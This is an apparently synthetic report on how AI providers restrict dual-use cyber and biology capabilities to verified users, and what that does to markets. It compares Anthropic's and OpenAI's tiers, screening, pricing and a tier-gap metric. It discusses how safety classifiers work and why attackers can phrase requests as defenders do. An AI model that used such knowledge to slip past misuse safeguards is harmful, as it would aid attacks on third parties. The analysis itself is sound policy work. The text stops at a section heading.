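# Market effects of restricting dual-use AI capabilities to verified users

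## What verified access is, and the older licensing systems it resembles

Verified access means that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model opens certain capabilities only to users whose identity, and usually purpose, it has checked. Everyone else gets a version that refuses or diverts requests in sensitive areas. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both began such programmes for cybersecurity in 2026, and that June Anthropic announced plans for a similar one in biology.

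In this report, a provider is a company that develops an AI model and sells access to it. The gate is the full set of rules and checks that determine who gets verified access, and a tier is one level of that access, with its own entry conditions and permitted uses. Safeguards are the refusals and automatic filters that block risky requests from ordinary users. Verified access relaxes them.

Restricting a strong AI tool to verified users affects competition among the firms that could use it. In penetration testing, for example, firms break into a client's systems with permission in order to report the weaknesses. A firm with the strongest model may find more weaknesses in a day than a rival without it. Competition officials and legislators have to weigh that effect against the harm the restriction prevents, so they need to know why providers restrict access.

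### Dual-use capabilities

A dual-use capability is something a model can do that serves both protection and attack. The standard example in cybersecurity is finding vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let an outsider read private data or take control of a machine. A security team that finds one in its own product writes a correction, known as a patch, while an intruder who finds the same one writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Both do the same work to find the flaw, and defenders often write an exploit too, to confirm that the flaw is real and urgent.

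For biology, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives an example from gene therapy. Adeno-associated viruses can carry genes into a patient's cells, and therapy designers need to predict how a genetic change will affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic tested its models on this task, using unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Its strongest models beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

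The obvious safeguard is a classifier, a separate AI system that scores each request and blocks the risky ones. Its weakness is that a request reveals little about the user's intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". That user may be preparing a patch or looking for a way into someone else's system.

Better engineering only partly removes the difficulty. If a defender and an attacker send identical requests, a filter that works from the text alone can't block one without blocking the other. Filters can separate the two groups only where they write differently, and an attacker who understands this will write as a defender would. Patterns across many requests provide more evidence than a single request, which is one reason Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic on its strongest models.

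Providers have responded with broad filters. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it diverted flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and acknowledged that the filters would catch some harmless ones. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. By October, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models blocked most cybersecurity work. An accountant would hardly notice these restrictions, while a biologist or a security engineer might find the model close to useless for the core of the job.

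### Checking the user

Verified access gives the provider information about the user that the request lacks. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), risk depends on the model, the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access. Axios described this in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

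Screening means the provider's checks on applicants and its later monitoring of their use. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that individuals who want OpenAI's trusted access go through a government ID check and a "know your customer" check like those banks perform. Since September 2026 they must also log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which makes a verified account harder to steal. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks applicants to describe their security work, requires more proof for the more dangerous tiers, and bans some uses, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, in every tier.

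An example with invented figures shows how such checks can help. Suppose answering a certain request benefits society by 1 unit when the user is honest and harms it by 1,000 units when the user is malicious. Answering does more good than harm on average only if fewer than about one in 1,000 of the people who send the request are malicious. If one in 200 senders among the general public is malicious, the provider should block the request. But if a check turns away 95% of the malicious users and none of the honest ones, about one in 4,000 of the remaining users is malicious, and the provider should answer.

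If the harm rises from 1,000 units to 10,000, the threshold falls to one in 10,000 and the same check no longer suffices. The provider must then check more strictly or refuse everybody. Tiered access is based on this reasoning. The market effects also begin here, because real checks turn away some honest applicants, and stricter ones usually turn away more.

Verifying a user's identity does not reliably show what they intend to do. A person with a real passport and a real job can misuse a tool, and a criminal can take over an honest customer's account. Monitoring users after they gain access is meant to catch what the first check misses.

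### The safety case for a gate

Misuse of a model harms people who took no part in the sale. If a criminal uses one to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom, the provider still earns its fee and the criminal may collect the ransom, while patients are harmed. Economists call this an externality. Without intervention, buyers and sellers trade too much of a product that causes one, because the price leaves out the harm to others. The provider is also better placed than the hospital to prevent such harm. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack depends on which safeguards its developers install and how they test them.

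The other argument for verified access is about timing. If everyone receives a powerful model on the same day, attackers can start at once, while defenders must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and get it installed on every affected machine. Defenders also have less time than before. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic found its strongest models could turn newly disclosed vulnerabilities into working exploits within hours, a task that used to take weeks. Giving defenders access first lets them do the slow work of patching before attackers get the model.

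Anthropic built Project Glasswing on this argument. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported its launch on 7 April 2026. The project gave selected organisations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Apart from their resources, large software makers are useful participants because fixing one flaw in a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update. In June the project, which had about 50 participants, added another 150, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

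Security researchers had worked out the general strategy in 2025 under the name "differential access", in which developers control who gets advanced cyber capabilities in order to favour defenders. They proposed openly promoting low-risk capabilities, managing access to medium-risk ones, and denying access to the most dangerous by default, except to a few chosen defenders. Their reasoning is an argument against overly narrow access as well as unrestricted access. Attackers who cannot buy a model may steal one, build their own, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. A provider that shuts out defenders along with attackers may therefore leave the defenders worse off. Admitting honest users widely serves safety as well as competition.

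A head start also helps only as far as defenders use it. In October 2026, six months into Glasswing, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A known flaw remains open until someone repairs it. The head start is also temporary. OpenAI wrote in February that many providers would soon offer cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, so restricting access does little more than delay their spread. The timing argument looks even weaker in biology, because people can't be protected from a new threat as quickly as software can be patched. The case for restricting access there rests mainly on the severity of the harm to third parties.

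### How the gates developed during 2026

The outline below covers events from OpenAI's first pilot to the pause on general releases that Anthropic disclosed at the end of November, as reported in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI pilots Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI |
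| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing | Nolan |
| 14 April | OpenAI adds tiers and reserves a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest | OpenAI |
| 9 June | Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, for Glasswing partners (a US government order interrupted access to both three days later) | Anthropic |
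| 6 October | Anthropic opens a three-tier Cyber Verification Program to applicants | Anthropic |
| 30 November | Anthropic discloses that it has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve | CyberScoop |

In April OpenAI was planning for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, while Axios put the number of organisations getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview at about 40. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI nonetheless limited GPT-5.4-Cyber at first to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, so the difference in access was smaller at the top tier than between those overall figures. Anthropic later moved towards open applications. In August it also made Mythos 5 available inside its own product Claude Security, as announced in *Bringing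 the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

The November pause could instead widen the gap between verified users and everyone else. It covers general release, but Anthropic's October terms promise verified users new models as they arrive, so they may get a new model while the pause lasts.

### Controlled drugs

Governments have long restricted access to useful but dangerous goods, and two American systems have done so for decades. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 covers drugs such as morphine, which relieves pain but is addictive. The Act sorts drugs into five schedules by their accepted medical use, their potential for abuse and the dependence they cause. Schedule I contains drugs with no accepted medical use in the United States, such as heroin. Schedule II contains the most tightly controlled drugs that doctors may still prescribe, including fentanyl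 and oxycodone. The rules ease gradually from there to Schedule V, which includes some cough medicines with a little codeine.

Nearly every business that handles these drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), including manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies, hospitals and prescribing doctors. Registered parties may supply the drugs only to one another or to patients, who need a valid prescription instead of a registration. They also keep records so that inspectors can trace shipments. A drug that leaves this closed chain is described as "diverted".

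Sellers must also monitor their buyers. A drug wholesaler must run a system for detecting suspicious orders, meaning those that are unusual in size or frequency or depart from the customer's normal pattern, and must report them to the DEA. An AI provider that monitors verified accounts for signs of attack does a similar job with better information. The wholesaler can't track the pills after delivery, whereas the provider can usually see how customers use the model and cut them off at once.

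### Export licences

Export licensing starts with the item and its destination. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the Commerce Control List, which gives technical descriptions of goods, software and technology with both military and civilian uses. An exporter looks up the item on the list and checks it against the destination country to see whether the sale needs a licence. Most ordinary commercial goods do not need one.

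The rules also depend on the buyer. The Bureau keeps an Entity List of organisations that face special licence requirements, and an exporter who knows that a customer intends a prohibited use must stop even if the item is on no list. Officials can inspect a buyer before granting a licence, and can check afterwards whether the goods are at the location given in the paperwork.

Licence exceptions let whole classes of trade go ahead without an application. One, for authorised cybersecurity exports, covers certain tools for intruding into computers. It does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission. Like AI providers now, officials had to control access to something that can be used for defence or attack, and they made the decision depend on the customer and on authorisation.

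Verified access closely resembles these systems in most respects. Schedules correspond to tiers, registration to identity checks, and reports of suspicious orders to monitoring. The main difference is who controls access. A public agency decides who may handle morphine or export a listed item, under published rules, and someone it refuses can contest the decision through a formal procedure. With verified access, a private company writes the rules, judges the applicants and sells the product. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies. The government is involved only in parts of the system, such as reviewing applications for Anthropic's highest tier. Because Anthropic and OpenAI both sell security products, some of the applicants they judge may also be their competitors.

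### The economic terms

Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices above the competitive level, or let quality slip, without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. A barrier to entry is anything that makes selling in a market harder for new firms than for established ones. Verification can be such a barrier. In some cases, for example, Anthropic's terms require a small testing firm to have existed for a year before it qualifies for a tier, so a new firm must wait to meet a requirement that older firms already satisfy.

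Foreclosure means denying competitors an input or customers they need, so that they compete less effectively or leave. A single refusal rarely forecloses a competitor, because the input must matter to its business and lack good substitutes. A testing firm that Anthropic turns away but OpenAI accepts has probably suffered little more than an inconvenience.

Economic rent is income above what a competitive market would pay, earned because entry is restricted. Suppose fifty firms could run an AI-assisted security test for $20,000 per test, including normal profit, but only ten have access to the model. If the price settles at $26,000, the extra $6,000 is rent. Rent is measured against the price of the same test under open entry. Customers may well pay more for an AI-assisted test than for an ordinary one because it is better, and that part of the premium is not rent. Rent-seeking is spending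 effort or money to win or keep rent without producing anything more, as when the ten firms lobby to keep out an eleventh.

### The questions for an assessor

The order matters, because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary.

1. What are the terms of entry? This covers who may apply, what they must prove and what they may do once inside.
2. How much does a user gain from being inside, and for how long? The tier gap, written τ, expresses how far the gated capability exceeds the generally available one on a scale from 0 to 1. Where τ is close to zero, exclusion does little commercial harm.
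3. Can firms outside the gate still compete? The answer depends partly on the excluded share, written κ, which is the fraction of the relevant customers who cannot get the capability.
4. What does entry cost individuals, researchers and small firms, including those who would qualify but never apply?
5. Which countries' users stay outside, whatever their qualifications?
6. Who collects the rent, and does anyone spend money to protect it?
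7. When providers compete for the same verified customers, do they loosen their screening or tighten it?
8. Would a different design give the same protection at a lower cost to competition?

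## Who may enter, and on what terms

Anthropic and OpenAI use their access terms to decide who may buy, how many employees may use the product, what work they may do with it, and whether they may sell the results. In most markets, price settles these matters. An assessor can therefore treat the terms as market rules and check which legitimate sales each clause prevents, as well as which dangerous ones. For example, requiring proof of past work can keep out new firms along with impostors.

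Both companies publish most of these rules in help-centre articles, and the rules change quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic aimed to answer applications to its Cyber Verification Program within seven business days and was not yet reviewing applications to build products for customers. By early December it had set separate response-time targets for the two lower tiers but none for the highest, and had opened applications for one kind of product. Anyone judging a refusal needs the terms from the date of the application. The terms below are from the start of December.

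### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic sells Claude through subscription plans and an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software call the model. Only paying customers can join the programme. Those on individual plans or the small-business Team plan are limited to the lowest tier, Defense Access. Organisations need an Enterprise plan or an API account to apply for the two higher tiers, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Every tier includes the same models, among them Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest for cybersecurity, but higher tiers relax more of the safeguards.

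Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic uses an outside firm, Persona, for these checks, and *Identity verification on Claude* rules out photocopies and digital IDs. Applicants also describe their security work and confirm that their accounts have basic protections. From 15 December those protections include a phishing-resistant login method, and members may no longer use long-lived API keys, the passwords that let software call the model. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

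Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with permission. It covers penetration testing, the writing of exploits and the development of offensive tools. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and every administrator of the account counts towards the limit. An organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under the cap. Applicants must also confirm that they run background checks, control the devices their testers use and restrict outgoing network traffic. The evidence of competence depends on who is applying:

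- A cybersecurity or penetration testing firm needs one proof in its own name. It can be a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws, or authority to assign entries in that list. Full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, also counts, as does a testing accreditation such as CREST.
- A smaller testing firm with none of those proofs needs four things together: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.
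- A company's in-house team needs proof of a wider security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate, along with the name of its lead, its rough size and evidence of its skill. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Government teams face similar demands but don't have to prove a wider security programme. Anthropic warns that meeting a description does not guarantee approval.

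The barrier to new firms is lower than the small-firm rule alone suggests, because security firms can qualify under a separate evidence rule. A firm founded six months ago fails the small-firm test on age alone, but a single recent CVE credit in its own name satisfies the evidence rule, which sets no minimum age. A capable new entrant can therefore avoid the one-year wait if it finds a flaw worth listing and gets the credit issued to the firm instead of to an employee.

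Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications in two weeks, but says high demand is making reviews take longer. Applicants who already qualify for Defense Access get it while they wait.

Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. It allows up to 25 users. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they can't do under Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, because Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use Defense Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government and sets no target time for a decision. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without a fresh approval for current models, so organisations that Anthropic chose in the spring have skipped a review that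 newcomers must pass.

A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The wait is short, but the company that refused the first application also reviews the new one. Anthropic has an appeal form for people who think it wrongly banned their account, and a help form for those who fail the identity check.

Applicants cannot fix some grounds for refusal, even by obtaining a certificate. In October Anthropic listed factors that included an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

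Anthropic's October wording gave the company a general power to review, narrow or withdraw access. The current wording links that power to policy violations, so members' access is somewhat more secure.

### Data as a condition of entry

Members must normally let Anthropic store what they send to the model, so that it can look for misuse. This condition is harder for security firms to accept than for most customers, because their requests may describe flaws that a client has not yet fixed, and some clients will not want another company to hold that information. Organisations that are already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's strongest models can keep the exemption for internal work. For others, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated monitoring runs on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

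The monitoring rule also affects the market for cloud computing. Anthropic requires human review of automated safety alerts by default. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's cloud customers use AI models from several developers, does not yet support this, so for now only Bedrock customers with a retention exemption can use the programme there. A firm without an exemption could apply through Google's or Microsoft's cloud, or directly to Anthropic. Equally trustworthy firms can therefore have different access depending on which cloud supplier they chose, perhaps years earlier.

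### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI now runs its Trusted Access for Cyber programme under the name Daybreak, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research that the system's owner has authorised. OpenAI calls the relaxation of safeguards "reduced refusals".

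Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass the ID check, and register a physical security key. OpenAI does not accept a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager as a substitute for the key. It also does not offer Daybreak in every region.

An organisation's administrator submits one application covering both the API and ChatGPT. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities, its planned work and the account it will use. It then weighs identity, trust, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That last factor concerns social benefit more than honesty, and a trustworthy consultancy with twelve local clients would find this harder to show than a company whose software millions of people use. The criterion makes sense if OpenAI can review only a limited number of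 applicants, but it probably favours large firms.

The name of the tier reveals only part of what a customer gets, because reduced refusals apply to different models in each.

| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
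| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals after a separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue can use GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model, only with the standard safeguards, and can get reduced refusals only on GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. An employee with Blue whose employer holds Red can also get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to all Blue users. At Anthropic, an individual with Defense Access can use the company's strongest cyber model right away, but only for defensive work.

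GPT-6 Cyber is in effect a third tier. To use it, an organisation with Red access must get separate approval and complete an extra security setup, which includes registering the internet addresses from which it will send requests. Every organisation with Red access can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, the previous specialised model.

OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak. This protects screening from commercial pressure and stops large customers from using their budgets to get access ahead of others. It also gives businesses less certainty than an ordinary supply contract would, since a firm may commit to OpenAI's products and still not get the capability it wanted.

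OpenAI sets no target time for decisions, and its support staff cannot override a verification result or explain the checks behind it. Some applicants get another attempt. Members can also lose access for reasons unrelated to misuse. For example, an individual whose account no longer has a qualifying security key may lose approval, and must then repeat identity verification and review even after adding a new key.

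OpenAI recently corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected by the fault. It apologised for the error but told those users to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. Those who relied on Blue for paid work bore the consequences of OpenAI's mistake.

### Using the model for customers

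Many companies hire outside specialists to test their systems, so a security firm needs to know whether it may use the gated model on a client's behalf. By default, Anthropic allows only internal use, meaning work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Bug bounty research also counts as internal if the researcher does it independently and within the bounty programme's rules. Work for a customer needs a second approval, which Anthropic gives separately for each service or product. It distinguishes three kinds:

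- In a managed service, the firm's own staff use Claude and give the customer only finished work that they have reviewed. Anthropic accepts applications.
- In a constrained product, customers use something the firm has built, such as a scanner, but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications only for defensive products under Defense Access, and it requires data retention.
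- An unconstrained product is anything else, including a tool in which customers can write their own instructions to the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications.

The categories are based on a view of risk that Anthropic set out in August. Anthropic considers direct access the most dangerous because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A customer who receives only a patch or an alert has far less opportunity to do so.

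A small penetration-testing firm does nearly all its work for clients, yet it must get approval for internal use, through Red Team Access, before it can apply to offer a managed service. Anthropic aims to complete the two reviews in about three weeks, two for Red Team Access and one for the service, but Red Team reviews are already running late. An officer of the firm must sign off the second application, and nobody can edit it after submission. A client cannot apply on the firm's behalf, because Anthropic wants outside testers to apply themselves. If the firm starts serving clients before it has approval, Anthropic may remove it from the programme.

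OpenAI's rules appear stricter. Its customers may not resell Daybreak, embed it in a product or give outside users access to it. But OpenAI permits members to test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, which a penetration-testing contract provides. It is therefore unclear whether a consultant with Daybreak Red may use it on a paying client's network. The work may be allowed because the client has authorised the test and never uses the model. But testing for a fee could also count as a customer-facing workflow, which OpenAI forbids. A firm in this position would be safer getting a written answer before it signs the client.

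Firms that serve others can apply to OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which has one route for security products that include OpenAI's capabilities and another for managed services in which the partner's trained staff operate the model. A firm submits a form, and if OpenAI likes the proposed workflow, it contacts the firm, helps build and check the service, and then allows a launch. OpenAI guarantees neither inclusion nor a timeline. Anthropic has detailed rules for outside use and a target timeline of about a week, while admission to OpenAI's program depends more on which firms OpenAI selects.

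Enterprise customers can use Anthropic's own security product, Claude Security, without joining the verification programme. It scans code they own with the company's strongest cyber model and returns findings and suggested fixes. When the product added Mythos 5 in August, customers paid only for ordinary usage. A rival that wants to sell a similar scanner built on Claude must first get Anthropic's approval. Whether that puts the rival at a real disadvantage depends on what it could use instead of Claude.

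Some defenders can get help without passing through any tier. Anthropic began offering free regular scans to open-source projects in October, along with a programme that sends models and engineers to teams protecting industrial control systems in sectors such as power and water. It has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. These routes let people who would struggle with an application benefit from the model, though Anthropic selects who receives the credits.

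### Prices

Providers charge for these models by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word, and set separate prices for input, which the customer sends, and output, which the model writes. Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. That is about a third of the $25 and $125 it announced in April for Glasswing participants once their free credits ran out.

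In August OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Cyber at $12.50 for input and $75 for output, more than three times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol ($4 and $20), the general model it used for Blue at the time. Some of that gap came from a promotional price on Sol, which OpenAI was due to end on 30 November. But GPT-5.6 Cyber also costs more than the newer general model GPT-6 Astra ($10 and $50). Customers who buy Cyber through Amazon's cloud pay AWS another 10%.

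At these rates, a security review that used 200 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $3,250 with GPT-5.6 Cyber, $2,000 with Mythos 5.2 and $1,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol at its August price. The comparison is rough because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job and providers discount repeated input. For a professional firm charging thousands of dollars per test, the usage fee is a real cost but probably a smaller obstacle than approval. The fee would be a greater burden for an independent researcher without a client.

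### Biology

Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place in every cybersecurity tier, so biologists must apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. In September IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, described that programme as invite-only, but Anthropic now tells life scientists that they can apply for Mythos 5.2. The move to open applications may be incomplete, because on one of its sign-up forms, *Claude Mythos access*, Anthropic offers only to notify organisations that may be eligible.

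GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's restricted model for life-sciences research. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation with an organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. They also need a biology research purpose that fits the organisation's mission, and OpenAI may ask for further documents. The mission requirement has no direct counterpart in OpenAI's published cyber rules, and it could be awkward for a young company whose plans are still changing. The affiliation requirement makes it hard for unaffiliated researchers to qualify.

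Companies can use GPT-Rosalind in approved workflows after a governance review, while government and public-health teams request access through a separate route. OpenAI charges enterprise customers $5 for input and $25 for output for GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research, half the price of GPT-6 Astra, its leading general model. OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity model costs more than Astra.

Groups building defences against disease can avoid the charge. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access for work such as early detection of outbreaks, open to qualified applicants from any country. Universities, non-profit organisations, government-affiliated teams and small to mid-sized companies are eligible. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, applicants describe the project, its budget, their team, their security controls and how they will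 share the results. OpenAI prioritises projects with a clear plan for sharing. It reviews proposals as they arrive and gives no detailed feedback on those it rejects, but applicants can revise and resubmit.

This programme works more like a research grant than a licence. A company that wants to keep its results private may meet every safety requirement and still be a weak candidate for free use, in which case it would have to seek paid access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes one paid route, which gives vetted institutions a less restricted version of OpenAI's services. It is open only to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before granting access.

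### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so they received the restricted model early for their own security work. They also sell access to it through their clouds to approved customers. A customer of either cloud has to link its cloud account before applying. Anthropic, which competes with both companies in AI, then decides which customers they can sell the model to.

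Those positions do not show how Google or Microsoft treats dual-use capabilities in its own models. An assessor has to check the current terms of both companies, and of Meta and xAI, before deciding that a firm refused by Anthropic or OpenAI cannot get those capabilities elsewhere.

### The cybersecurity terms side by side

| Term | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
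| Who can apply | Individuals for Defense Access; organisations for all three tiers | Individuals for Blue; organisations for Blue and Red |
| Evidence | Identity or business check and a description of the work; proof of competence for Red Team; proof of authority for Specialized | Identity check and physical key for individuals; organisational review for others |
| Target time | Two days for Defense, two weeks for Red Team, none for Specialized | None |
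| After a refusal | New application after seven days | Another attempt in some cases; support staff cannot override the result |
| Users | No default limit for Defense; 75 for Red Team; 25 for Specialized | Administrators assign access |
| Work for customers | Separate approval for each service or constrained product | Partner programme |
| Data | Retention required, with exemptions | Zero retention is a separate arrangement |
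| Loss of access | Policy violations, including unapproved service to customers | Policy decisions; for individuals, also lapses in plan or account security |

### A checklist of clauses

These questions apply to any provider's terms, and a refused applicant can use them to find the clause that caused the trouble.

1. Who can apply? Look beyond the eligibility clause. The subscription plan, the cloud supplier, the country and a cap on users can each exclude a customer who meets the stated conditions.
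2. What evidence must they give? Separate the proofs a competent firm can produce this week from those that take a year to acquire, and check whether one can stand in for another.
3. When will the provider decide? A target is not a promise. Find out whether a second approval can begin before the first is complete, and whether the applicant gets any access in the meantime.
4. Can someone else review a refusal? Check whether the provider gives reasons, how soon the applicant can try again, and whether a person who did not make the original decision will look at it.
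5. What may members do? Compare the permitted tasks with the firm's actual work, and check which models the tier covers. Approval may leave the newest model under standard safeguards.
6. May they serve customers? Look for separate rules on reports written by staff, products with limited output, and direct access for clients. Note whether the provider sells a competing product.
7. How can they lose access? Check the grounds, the notice period, what happens to client work already under way, and whether correcting the problem restores access or sends the member back to the start.

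## How large the advantage is, and how long it lasts

Restricting a capability to verified users changes a market only if that capability is better than what everyone else can get. A testing firm that Anthropic refuses may lose clients to an approved rival, or it may find that another model does the job just as well. The outcome depends on how much more capable the restricted tier is than the general one, what share of firms are excluded, and how many months pass before those firms can get something equal.

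### Two measures and their product

The tier gap τ and the excluded share κ come from Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, a working paper on how AI providers might disadvantage the companies that build on their models. The tier gap compares scores on a stated set of tests:

τ = (gated score − general score) ÷ gated score

If the gated model solves 80 of 100 tasks and the generally available one solves 60, τ is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. For the excluded share, Besanson counts paying customers:

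κ = 1 − (customers admitted ÷ customers counted)

Besanson multiplies the capability gap between the models, τ, by the share of customers without access to the better one, κ. The product τκ is the average shortfall across all customers counted, because those with access lose nothing and those without it lose τ. It is zero if the models are equally good or if every customer has access.

For Project Glasswing in April 2026, Besanson set τ at 0.25 to 0.40, based on the benchmark gap between Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic sold to all paying customers. With κ at 0.95, τκ is 0.24 to 0.38. Besanson proposes that τκ above 0.2, without adequate transparency from the provider, should be one of four conditions for regulating it. Besanson presents these values as illustrations, and an assessor can redo the calculation with better inputs.

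### Who counts as excluded

The κ of 0.95 does not follow from Besanson's definition. Besanson counts about 12 Glasswing partners and more than 300,000 business customers, which makes κ about 0.99996. Even with the roughly 200 partners Glasswing had by June, κ is 0.9993.

In Besanson's proof, κ is instead the excluded share of the provider's downstream rivals, the developers who build on its model and also compete with it. With twelve partners, κ would be 0.95 if there were 240 such rivals.

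Correcting κ only moves the range from 0.24–0.38 to 0.25–0.40, because κ is close to 1 and so the product stays close to τ. The choice of denominator matters much more once a provider starts admitting many people, and 300,000 is a poor choice because most of those customers have no use for a model that writes exploits.

One alternative is to count everyone who needs the capability. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. That total is a suitable denominator for the safety question of how many defenders still lack those tools. A competition official should instead count the firms that sell the same service, because a penetration-testing firm without Mythos may well lose a client to an approved competitor, whereas a hospital without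 it does not lose patients to a hospital that has it.

The table applies Besanson's range for τ to each denominator. The market of 1,000 competing firms is invented.

| Who is counted | Admitted | κ | τκ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besanson's stated value | about 12 | 0.95 | 0.24–0.38 |
| 300,000 business customers | 12 | 0.99996 | 0.25–0.40 |
| 300,000 business customers | 200 | 0.9993 | 0.25–0.40 |
| 200,000 organisations and people who need it | 200 | 0.999 | 0.25–0.40 |
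| 1,000 competing firms | 50 | 0.95 | 0.24–0.38 |
| 1,000 competing firms | 200 | 0.80 | 0.20–0.32 |
| 1,000 competing firms | 600 | 0.40 | 0.10–0.16 |

Now that Anthropic accepts open applications, it could lower τκ to 0.2 by admitting a fifth of the relevant customers if τ is 0.25, or half of them if τ is 0.40. That would take 40,000 to 100,000 approvals among 200,000 potential users, but only 200 to 500 among 1,000 specialist firms, which the programme could plausibly reach within months. The same programme can therefore admit a large share of competitors while admitting only a small share of defenders.

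The October tiers also make "admitted" ambiguous, because a testing firm with only Defense Access is partly inside. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 firms have Red Team Access, 400 have Defense Access and 300 have nothing, and that τ is 0.40 for a firm with nothing. The product is 0.12 if the Defense firms count as inside and 0.28 if they count as outside. If Defense Access closes half the gap, τ is 0.20 for those firms and the product is (300 × 0.40 + 400 × 0.20) ÷ 1,000, or 0.20. An assessor should therefore ask a provider for its approvals by tier and line of business, not just a single total.

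### What to compare the gated model with

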